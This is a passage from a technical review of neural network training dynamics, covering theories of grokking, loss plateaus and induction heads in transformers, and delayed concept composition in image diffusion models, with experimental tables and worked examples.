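The evidence for a second new effect, semi-grokking, is weaker. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture, though the theory doesn't require this. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six settled at partial generalisation, one of them at 83% accuracy. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have done the same with more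 training.

The theory also takes it as given that the general circuit is slower to learn, which is the part that the next explanation addresses.

### From fixed features to learned ones

In the lazy regime, a network's weights move so little that its features stay almost fixed, and it behaves like a linear model that can only reweight them. In the rich regime, the features change. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network groks when it fits the training data using its initial features and learns better ones only later.

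They give three conditions for the delay. The network has to start in the lazy regime. Its initial features have to be a poor fit for the task, meaning that the main directions of its tangent kernel don't line up with the labels. And the dataset has to be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

If this is right, putting a network in the rich regime from the start should remove the delay. Shrinking the initial weights, scaling down the output or scaling up the targets would each do this. Each change makes the initial outputs smaller relative to the targets, so the network has to change its features to reach them. *Position* (2025), which analyses simplified linear models, reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in these ways in various settings. Rescaling the output or the targets is a cleaner test than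 shrinking the initial weights, because smaller weights would also shorten the delay if grokking were just a slow reduction in weight size.

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, notes that Kumar and colleagues demonstrated grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Feature learning can thus produce grokking without explicit pressure towards smaller weights.

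### Better representations and smaller weights

Another view is that arithmetic networks generalise late because they are slow to form a good representation of the numbers. *Omnigrok* (2022) combines this with an explanation based on weight size. When the weights are large, the training loss can be low while the test loss is high, so a network that starts with large weights fits its data quickly and generalises only after the weights have slowly shrunk. *Omnigrok* also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect is weaker and appears only in an unusual set-up. It attributes the stronger effect in arithmetic to the need to learn a representation.

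If a missing representation causes the delay, supplying a good one should shorten it. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) tested this for addition modulo 113 by starting some networks with number representations made of sines and cosines. In other networks, they controlled size directly by rescaling each internal representation to length 1 after every operation and fixing the length of the output weights for each answer. They counted a run as successful if test accuracy passed 95% within 50,000 epochs.

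| Initial number representations | Lengths fixed? | Weight decay? | Successful runs | Mean epoch of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Yes | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Sines and cosines | No | Yes | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Sines and cosines | No | No | 0 of 10 | – |
| Random | Yes | No | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Sines and cosines | Yes | No | 10 of 10 | 720 |

Supplying the representation helped, but it was not enough without weight decay or fixed lengths. Fixing the lengths helped much more, possibly because the network then can't reduce its training loss just by enlarging its outputs, so changing its features does more to reduce the loss. Hampton and colleagues caution that their experiment can't separate the effect of the geometry from that of output size. However, the version with sines and cosines failed in all ten runs on addition modulo 59 and in all runs with ten or more layers.

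These results add to the evidence that grokking doesn't require weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step run used the Adam optimiser with no weight decay. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) cites further examples, including two-layer networks that Gromov trained on modular arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues, however, found no grokking in their own networks without some form of regularisation. Prieto and colleagues, also cited in *To Grok Grokking*, traced some failures to grok without regularisation to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Failures with that cause are weak evidence that weight decay is necessary in principle.

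Weight decay usually makes generalisation faster. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because the transition can still happen without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as well established but the causal link as unclear.

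### What the 2026 theories establish

Xu and colleagues gave the first complete proof that grokking occurs, for a linear model with fixed features, trained by gradient descent with weight decay. They proved that the model, which has more weights than training examples, fits the training data early, that its error on new data stays high long afterwards, and that this error eventually becomes arbitrarily small, given enough examples.

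A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that the correct output is always zero, so both weights should be zero, but the training examples depend only on the first weight. New examples depend on both. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, the two weights change as follows at each step:

first weight → first weight × (1 − 0.1 − 0.0001)

second weight → second weight × (1 − 0.0001)

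The squared error on the training data falls to 1% of its initial value in 22 steps. The second weight affects only new examples, so weight decay alone reduces it. Its contribution to the squared error takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 1%. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the 23,000 steps but leaves the 22 steps almost unchanged.

This model learns no features, so grokking by itself is not evidence of feature learning. The example also shows that delayed generalisation need not be sudden. The second weight's contribution to the error takes about 530 steps to fall by 10% and another 11,000 to reach 10% of its starting value, so the improvement is gradual from the beginning.

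The proofs for neural networks are less complete. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* analyses a fast phase, in which a network reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data. Xu and colleagues object that the analysis doesn't prove that the first solution generalises badly or that the last one generalises well. They find similar gaps in earlier proofs about the move from lazy to rich training.

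Pracher and colleagues offer a theory of what drives feature learning after a network has fitted its data. It applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, written c^D. They train with a squared loss and weight decay. Because weight decay holds the outputs back, a small error remains even when every training answer is right. If the tangent kernel stays fixed, they proved that the share of the target left as error in a given direction is

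Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ is the strength of the kernel in that direction. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the share is 2% for a direction of strength 1 and 50% for one of strength 0.02. The network's initial features thus leave the largest relative errors in the directions they represent worst.

These errors keep changing the features. Pracher and colleagues approximate the process by following one useful direction and assuming that the kernel there strengthens at a rate proportional to the remaining error in that direction. In this approximation, the number of steps until generalisation is roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). If the decay is too strong, the network fits its training data but never generalises, and if it is stronger still, the network can't fit the training data.

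Pracher and colleagues trained networks on modular addition at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and found the predicted scaling. A transformer showed the same scaling at 1,890 combinations, although it doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They note that this scaling can't confirm feature learning, because linear models with fixed features follow it too. Better evidence is that the kernel's sine and cosine structure continued to develop after training accuracy had stopped rising.

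Researchers still disagree about whether grokking is a first-order phase transition. According to Leon, Rubin and colleagues interpret it as one in which some neurons abruptly specialise, but Zhang and colleagues found no barrier of the kind that a strict first-order transition would involve. Leon also suggests that many of the rival explanations describe the same process at different levels. For example, a slow move to smaller weights could strengthen an efficient circuit, and that circuit could consist of newly learned features.

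### When the measurement is taken

Researchers often compare networks by measuring their representations at the moment test accuracy rises. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, an audit from July 2026, tested whether such measurements describe the solution that a network finally reaches. The main measure was effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of representations uses:

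effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total squared strength that lies in direction i. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 90% of the squared strength and the other has 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

Truong trained small networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59, holding the overall size of the weights at a different level in each group of runs. The effective rank of the number representations kept falling long after the networks had generalised. When test accuracy reached 90%, the effective rank was typically three to five times its eventual value, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

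Two neighbouring weight levels for addition show how this can mislead:

| Weight level | Effective rank when test accuracy rises | Effective rank after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

A researcher who stopped at the transition would conclude that the two settings lead to almost equally complex solutions. The first group never quite reached perfect test accuracy, and its representations barely compressed.

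In the networks without attention, the compression finished a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after generalisation, which is about as long as generalisation took. Truong presents this as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who reported that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as the test loss drops. The lag depends on the architecture. Adding a common normalisation layer to a transformer reduced the share of the compression completed before generalisation from 87% to 25%, although this comparison used few runs.

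Measuring later in training doesn't guarantee a final value either. With weak weight decay, the effective rank in some runs held steady at about 22, then fell to about 4 well after generalisation. Accuracy can also change late. In Hampton and colleagues' standard two-layer networks, all 25 runs passed 95% test accuracy, but 22 of them later fell back to 95% or below, and two were still there when training ended.

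The audit casts doubt on comparisons that use a single measurement at the transition, such as a claim that stronger weight decay leads to simpler solutions. Truong doesn't identify any published study that reached a false conclusion this way. The problem is less likely to affect studies that follow a measure throughout training, such as Nanda and colleagues', which continued to epoch 40,000. Their restricted loss also measures how well a known algorithm performs, whereas effective rank only describes the shape of a representation. Hampton and colleagues' fastest networks generalised while barely compressing their number representations, so a low rank is not a reliable sign that a network has found the general rule.

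### Known algorithms and repeated data

In modular addition, researchers can calculate how well a partly formed algorithm would perform on its own, a measure called restricted loss, and check the result on every possible input. They can also remove the algorithm to see what the network has memorised. Researchers have no comparable measures for most concepts. For example, they can choose the colours in an image generator's training pictures, but they have no formula for how the network should compute blue. Even in modular addition, restricted loss works only for networks that use a few key frequencies.

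Small tasks may also make the transition unusually clean. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation relies on two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

Training on these small tasks differs from training large models mainly in how often the data is repeated. By the end of cleanup, Nanda and colleagues had used each of their 3,830 pairs 14,000 times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves much less opportunity for a long gap between fitting the data and generalising. Xu and colleagues cite reports of grokking in large language models, but the small-task results suggest that it depends on limited data. Nanda and colleagues' network generalised immediately when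 trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but didn't generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on only 10% or 20%.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. The training and test losses fell together, so there was no grokking. The loss on individual digits of the answer still dropped abruptly. One of these drops, near step 270, did not show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. When they trained on a fixed set of 700 examples instead, the network first memorised them and generalised later. Limited data therefore explains the delay in this task, but not the abrupt drops.

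## Loss plateaus in transformers trained on synthetic sequences

Transformers trained on many artificial sequence tasks, including five-digit addition, show abrupt drops in the loss that don't depend on repeated data. Much of the evidence about the cause of these drops points to attention.

A transformer keeps a representation of each token in a sequence, and attention heads move information between these representations. At each position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query matches the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights for all pairs of positions make up the head's attention pattern. The rest of the network processes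 each position separately, so a token can affect the prediction at another position only through attention.

Researchers who write the rule behind a task know which tokens matter for each answer, and so which attention pattern the network needs. They can supply that pattern during training to see what changes, and they can make the task harder by lengthening the sequence or adding possible answers. They can also generate new examples at every step, which rules out grokking.

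### What the network does on the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on seven tasks of this kind. Their main example is a moving sum. The network is given 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and must output the first number unchanged, then the sum of each later number and the one before it, modulo 17. The inputs 5, 9, 14 give the outputs 5, 14, 6, because 9 + 14 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17.

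The network soon learned to copy the first number, but it got most of the other outputs wrong until the loss suddenly dropped. Partial solutions appeared in other tasks too. In multi-digit addition, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. When it had to reorder a list, it first produced the right items in the wrong order.

On the plateau, the network also tended to repeat the same token. The share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 80% within 50 steps, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The representations at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with their average cosine similarity reaching about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. Gopalani and Hu call these effects repetition bias and representation collapse. Neither was present before training, and the collapse appeared just after the attention layer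 but not just before it.

Even in a running-total task where consecutive outputs always differ, the network used only a few distinct tokens and the similarity reached 0.8, so repetition in the training data is not the cause. Transformers seem to learn constant sequences easily. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no plateau, and a single training step raised the similarity to about 0.5.

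Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of attention on the right positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Repetition and similarity were already falling by then. This is the same kind of hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found in sparse parity, except that Gopalani and Hu knew the target pattern in advance.

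The same symptoms occur at the start of language-model training. Gopalani and Hu had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 test questions. Similarity started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600.

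These measurements don't show that slow attention learning causes the collapse in language models, because a model that has learned only the overall token frequencies will also make nearly the same prediction everywhere. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to those frequencies at step 256.

### Changing attention during training

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention affects the plateau's length by multiplying the attention on the correct positions in the moving-sum task by a constant. With a factor of 10 from the first step, the network learned faster, and similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

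They also copied parts of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch. When they copied the embeddings and the query and key weights, the new network had the right attention pattern from the start and learned without a significant plateau. Similarity then peaked at about 0.45, or 0.15 if they also copied the head's value and output weights. Copying only the feedforward layer (the part that processes each position separately), or only the embeddings and output layer, did not remove the plateau.

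Of the parts of the solution given to the network, only attention sped up learning. This comparison is important because any part might have been expected to help. Gopalani and Hu used a simplified attention without softmax. Softmax can itself slow training by making gradients very small, and the plateau was even longer when it was included.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* applies the same kind of intervention to two other tasks. In the first, the input is 16 random bits, and each output bit is the parity of a fixed set of three input bits, so the network has to learn 16 sparse parity problems at once. The loss fell in jumps. During the jump that the researchers examined, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to attending to the right three bits. The network learned the output bits in different orders in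 different runs. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right bits, the network learned the whole task almost immediately.

The second task uses a row of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The network had to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours did not affect the plateau's length, so the delay came from searching for the right neighbours in a long sequence.

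More attention heads made both tasks easier, as long as each head was large enough. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that extra heads shorten plateaus when differences in the initial weights decide which head learns first.

### Why attention learns slowly

Gopalani and Hu leave open why the right pattern takes so long to learn. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, give a partial answer for a simpler task, deciding whether a string contains a particular symbol. Their network has one attention head and an output weight βᵢ for each symbol. If γᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i, then raising that symbol's attention score changes the output at a rate of

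γᵢ × (βᵢ − average β)

where the average weights each symbol by its share of attention. If all the output weights are equal, this is zero, and attention has nothing to learn from. If the target symbol gets 10% of the attention and has an output weight of 2 while the others have 0, the rate is 0.1 × (2 − 0.2) = 0.18.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that the model solves the task if training takes one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then continues on the output weights. If the attention step comes first, starting from uniform attention, the model fails for at least one target symbol however well the output layer is trained afterwards. Training only one of the two layers also fails. When they trained both layers together, the output weights separated first and the attention followed.

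This seems to conflict with the moving-sum result, where a fully trained feedforward layer did not help attention to develop, but what that layer had learned may explain the difference. It had learned to add two clearly separated numbers, so it may provide little useful training signal to attention when its input is a blend of many. The output layer that helps attention start to develop may therefore differ from the final trained one.

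Softmax attention may also learn in stages, for the same reasons as the networks discussed earlier. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* analyses its training as a series of moves between saddles when some past positions matter more than others.

### A plateau at log K

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) presents a task whose plateau height is known in advance. Each input has a six-character string and a two-character selector. The string alone leaves K equally likely answers, and the selector determines which is correct. If K = 20, a network that ignores the selector can do no better than assign each candidate a probability of 1/20, for a loss of −ln(1/20), or about 3.0. A network that uses both parts can bring the loss close to zero.

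The loss of a four-layer transformer reached log K within a few hundred steps and stayed there, often for thousands of steps. For values of K from 3 to 36, the plateau was within a few per cent of log K. About halfway through the plateau, shuffling the selectors among the examples began to raise the loss, so the network was already using the selectors slightly while its loss was still high.

K determined the height of the plateau but not its length. With 10,000 examples in the dataset, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps for every K. Across ten dataset sizes, the plateau's length grew roughly as the dataset size to the power 1.19.

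Sahasrabudhe tested seven ideas about the plateau and rejected six:

| Proposed mechanism | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing gradients within groups hold the network in place | Longer wait with more groups | Almost no dependence on the number of groups |
| The network must cross a barrier | Noise shortens the wait | Noisier training took longer |
| The network learns one group of answers at a time | Some groups solved early | None of 200 groups solved halfway through the wait |
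| Wrong labels break the symmetry | Wrong labels shorten the wait | 20% wrong labels made it 16 times longer |
| Ambiguity sets the length | Longer wait with larger K | No effect at a fixed dataset size |
| A linear network is enough | A two-layer linear network escapes | Still at log K after 30,000 steps |
| Uneven curvature grows with K | Larger ratio of steepest to shallowest curvature | Inconclusive |

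The test with wrong labels is weak evidence about noise, because wrong labels also make the selector less informative. The test of learning group by group is more convincing, although the groups did not all switch at once. At K = 10, the share of groups with at least 80% of answers right rose from under 5% to over 80% between about steps 1,400 and 2,400. This rise isn't sudden by the measure used earlier, because it lasted about 70% as long as the period before it.

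The evidence on noise comes mainly from the learning rate. Raising it from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. But a higher learning rate also makes every step larger, so the delay may have come from the network bouncing along steep directions rather than from noise. Training with batches of 32 took 1.8 times as many examples as training with batches of 128, but batches of 64, 128 and 256 took similar numbers. Most of these results come from single runs. Where Sahasrabudhe repeated runs with three random starts, the waits varied widely, and the highest learning rate did not always give the longest wait.

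The effect of noise, if real, is evidence against theories in which the plateau is a local minimum and noise helps the network over a barrier. The curvature measurements are also evidence against these theories. The network was near a saddle on the plateau, where the smallest curvature was slightly negative (about −0.005 at K = 20).

But noise might be expected to help a network leave a saddle too. The equations of Saxe and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues contain no noise, and saddle accounts of attention such as *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) need some addition to explain how noise could delay the escape. Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise from small batches, which tends to push along steep directions, moves the network without helping it leave the saddle. The steepest curvature was about 2.8, some 560 times stronger than the curvature along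 the escape direction. Sahasrabudhe did not measure which way the noise pushed, so this explanation is possible but not established.

The free-energy account concerns the number of examples, not the number of training steps, so it may not conflict with the finding that the plateau's length doesn't depend on K, even though leaving the plateau lowers the loss by 3.6 at K = 36 and by only 1.6 at K = 5. Saddle-to-saddle theory may explain this finding better. Each combination of string and selector makes up 1/D of a dataset of D examples, whatever K is. If the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, as in a deep linear network, the plateau should lengthen roughly in proportion to D, and patterns of equal strength should be learned together. This is only an analogy, because a linear network can't solve the task, and it doesn't explain why the exponent is 1.19 rather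 than 1.

A partial solution doesn't always produce a plateau, either. In a version with two selectors and 20 candidates, using one selector would have narrowed the choice to four or five, but the loss fell from log 20 to near zero without an intermediate plateau.

### Induction heads

The best-studied attention mechanism continues repeated sequences. Suppose that a text contains the name "Tamsin Vale" and later the word "Tamsin" again. A transformer can predict "Vale" in two steps:

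1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Vale" attends to the token before it and copies in the information that this token was "Tamsin".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Tamsin" searches for a position that carries this information. It finds "Vale" and raises the probability that "Vale" comes next.

The method works even for names that were not in the training data, because it depends on the repetition and not on the words. It usually needs two layers, since the second head searches for information that the first head has added.

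*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks the formation of induction heads in a range of language models. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, so the rise took about as long as the training before it. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a bump. In large models, this period came only 1–2% of the way through training.

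One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues point out that the timing could still be misleading, because they had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models and both changes might have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which does the first step of the induction circuit automatically. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

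### Which part has to come first

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied parts of the circuit throughout training. Their transformer was given two labelled images, then a new copy of one of them, and had to output its label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorise them. On the plateau, it output one of the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. In the experiments below, the transformer had a single head in its second layer.

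| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching, copying the label | Drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
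| Previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth fall |
| Previous-token step and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token step, the matching step and the label-copying step. They compare these parts to three numbers whose product has to reach a target. As in a deep linear network, all three grow slowly while they are small, but if two are already in place, the third can improve steadily from the start.

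The separate parts also explain some delays. More kinds of image slowed matching, and more possible labels slowed copying. Either change delayed the drop in loss in the full network.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved the order in which the three parts of a simplified circuit emerge during training. Each part has one trainable number, which starts at zero, and the context holds N pairs of items and labels. At first, attention averages over the whole context, which includes the right label with a weight of about 1/N. The output step can learn from this average, so it emerges first, after a time proportional to N. Matching emerges second because it relies on the untrained first layer, which carries only a weak signal from the preceding item, and its gradient is therefore proportional to 1/N². The previous-token step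 emerges last, soon after the other two have given it a strong gradient. Doubling the number of pairs makes the whole process take about four times as long.

This order agrees with Han and Ghoshdastidar's result that the output layer has to move before attention. It differs from the order in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, where previous-token heads appeared in the stage before induction heads. In ordinary text, knowing the previous word helps prediction by itself, so a model can lower its loss by learning that step first, whereas in the task of Muşat and colleagues that step alone doesn't help.

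Longer contexts also have a different effect in ordinary text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences in a batch, B, and the length of each in tokens, C. They found that induction heads began to form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the length cuts the number of updates by about a third but raises the number of tokens by 30%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer context adds wrong answers to search through but still has only one label to predict. In text, it also adds predictions to learn from.

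Aoyama and colleagues then changed how many stretches of text contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping B and C fixed. Fewer repetitions made the induction heads strengthen more slowly without significantly changing when they began to form. At the lowest level, none formed. The batch and context formula predicts the timing well, but this second experiment is better evidence about the cause because it changes the pattern the heads use.

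### Causes and coincidences

Several changes occur during the plateau before the loss drops, but researchers have shown that only some of them shorten it. Directing attention to the right positions shortened the plateau in the moving-sum, parity and cell tasks. In the image-label task, the previous-token attention pattern alone made little difference, while the whole previous-token step helped a lot. A head can attend to the right token without passing on that token's content in a form a later head can use.

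The evidence that repetition and parallel representations prolong the plateau is weaker. Both decreased when Gopalani and Hu improved attention, which suggests that they are at least partly consequences of poor attention. Showing that they prolong the plateau would require keeping the representations apart without changing attention. Sahasrabudhe found that switching off one head in the middle of the transition raised the loss by 1.72 at K = 20, more than switching off any other head. The network was using that head, but this test also leaves open whether forming it earlier would have ended the plateau sooner.

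*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* applies this kind of intervention to language models trained on ordinary text. The researchers found the first Pythia checkpoint that could complete a given prompt, such as a repeated string of numbers, and copied the attention patterns of 16 of its heads into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right token, so the earlier model's other weights could already use the right patterns. The researchers had picked the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery would probably be smaller on a new one. They also changed attention only at inference, not during training, so the result shows what the earlier checkpoint lacked but not how much training time the right patterns would have saved.

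## Image generators that can combine concepts before prompts show it

At many points in training, Park and colleagues tried several ways of getting image generators to make a picture that ordinary prompts did not yet produce. Their approach is similar to copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint, which can show what that checkpoint lacked.

### Concept space and concept signal

They describe a picture by a list of numbers, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with one number for each concept, such as colour or size. A data-generating process G turns the list into a picture, G(z). They assume that the picture determines the list and that the concepts vary independently:

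P(z) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_d)

The concept space is the set of all lists that can occur. A class, such as large red circles, fixes some of the numbers in the list. A model has the capability to alter a concept if it can change that concept's number without changing the others, starting from any class in the training data.

In the circle experiment, turning a small red circle blue and shrinking a large blue one both give a small blue circle, the one class missing from training. The experiment therefore can't show the capability to change colour separately from the capability to change size.

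Concept signal measures how much the picture changes when a concept changes slightly:

σₖ = |∂G(z)/∂zₖ|

A diffusion model's loss compares pixels, so learning a concept lowers the loss more when the concept changes the pixels a lot. Park and colleagues varied the signal for colour by changing the contrast between red and blue. With the strong colours (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the squared difference per coloured pixel is 1.28. With the weak colours (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), it is 0.08, or 16 times smaller. They varied the signal for size by changing the difference in size between large and small circles.

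Stronger signals led to faster learning, with speed measured as one divided by the number of steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. This resembles deep linear networks, which learn stronger modes first. However, nobody can calculate the signal in photographs, because the data-generating process is unknown.

### The sharp turn

Park and colleagues used a separate classifier to judge the colour and size of each drawing, so they could plot a network's progress as a path with one axis for each concept. When prompted for a small blue circle, the network first drew a familiar class instead, either small red circles if the size signal was stronger or large blue circles if the colour signal was stronger. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. The path later turned sharply towards small blue circles. The more unequal the signals, the closer the path came to the familiar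 class before turning. The loss and accuracy curves did not clearly show when the turn happened.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), offers a simpler reason for sudden success on new combinations. If a network gets each of three concepts right 50% of the time, independently, it gets all three right 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, that rises to 73%. Steady progress on each concept can therefore look abrupt in the combined score. Plotting the concepts separately avoids this problem, and the resulting path still has a turn.

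Park and colleagues reproduced the shape of these paths with a toy equation. Suppose that size has the stronger signal, and let c and s be how blue and how small the drawn circle is, from 0 to 1. Then

dc/dt = (d(t) − c)/a and ds/dt = a(1 − s)

with d(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − t₀))), where a depends on the difference between the signals. (The printed formula has the two cases the other way round, which contradicts the accompanying text.) Size has a fixed target of 1, while the target for colour moves from 0 to 1 around time t₀. With a = 2 and t₀ = 10, s reaches 0.98 by t = 2, while c is only 0.002 at t = 5, 0.21 at t = 10 and 0.81 at t = 14. The path goes towards small red circles and then turns. But the researchers put the moving target and its timing into the equation themselves, so it describes the turn without deriving it.

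### Deriving a turn from training

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derived such a turn in a simpler task, in which a network has to return its input unchanged. The training points form one cluster on each axis, and the test point combines the positions of all the clusters, much as a small blue circle combines two familiar properties. If μₖ is the distance of cluster k from the origin, vₖ the variance along its axis and m the number of clusters, the concept's strength is

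aₖ = vₖ + μₖ²/m

After training for time t, a single-layer linear network whose weights start near zero has learned a share 1 − e^(−aₖt) of each concept k, where aₖ is larger for stronger concepts. The network therefore learns stronger concepts first, but its progress on a concept never reverses.

In a two-layer network that computes UUᵀx, the concepts interact. Each diagonal entry of UUᵀ passes a concept through to its own output and grows roughly as dw/dt = 2aₖw(1 − w), following the same S-shaped curve as in a deep linear network. The off-diagonal entries leak one concept into the output for another. With concept strengths of 2 and 0.5, the leak at first grows at a rate of 2.5, while the weaker concept's own entry grows at a rate of 1. If the leak is positive, the output for the weaker concept rises as if the network were learning it. Once the stronger concept's entry is close to 1, the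 leak shrinks at a rate of about 0.75, and the output falls back towards the familiar cluster until the weaker concept's own entry has grown. The error on the test point therefore falls, rises and falls again.

Yang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in diffusion models trained on the coloured circles, and reversed the order of learning by changing the colour contrast. The effect is weaker in simulations with many input dimensions, where progress slows but doesn't reverse. Under the theory, learning can also fail permanently if a leak suppresses the weaker concept's own entry before it grows. The theory doesn't explain why an intervention might work before an ordinary prompt does, because the simple task tests only ordinary inputs.

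### Ways of eliciting a small blue circle

To test for hidden capabilities, Park and colleagues trained five networks for 20,000 steps each at one level of colour contrast. An ordinary prompt for blue uses the colour values (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). An embedding module, a small network inside the generator, converts the prompt into a representation h, which the rest of the generator uses to draw the picture.

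One method exaggerated the colour in the prompt, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Another changed the representation:

h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

h_blue is the part of h in the direction of a very blue prompt, and h_large is the part in the direction of a large circle. Setting α to 1 doubles the blue part, and setting β to 1 removes the large part. The researchers tried four values each for α and β. A third method replaced the embedding module at each checkpoint with the one from the end of training.

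| Method | When small blue circles appeared |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | From about step 8,000 in some runs, never in others |
| Exaggerated colour | From about step 6,000 in all runs |
| Changed representation | From about step 6,000 in all runs |
| Final embedding module | From about step 6,000 in some runs only |

The exaggerated prompts and changed representations began to work at about the point where the path turned. Park and colleagues conclude that learning has two phases, in which the network first becomes able to combine the concepts and the embedding module later learns to use this ability when given an ordinary prompt. The third method directly supports this division, but only in some runs. *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the work, also suggests measuring how well the embedding separates the concepts.

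### Incomplete prompts and photographs

Real captions often leave out details, such as the "red" in "red strawberry". Park and colleagues show a modern image generator drawing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To study such underspecified prompts, they trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and masked the word for red in some of the red-triangle prompts. They then asked the networks for a blue triangle.

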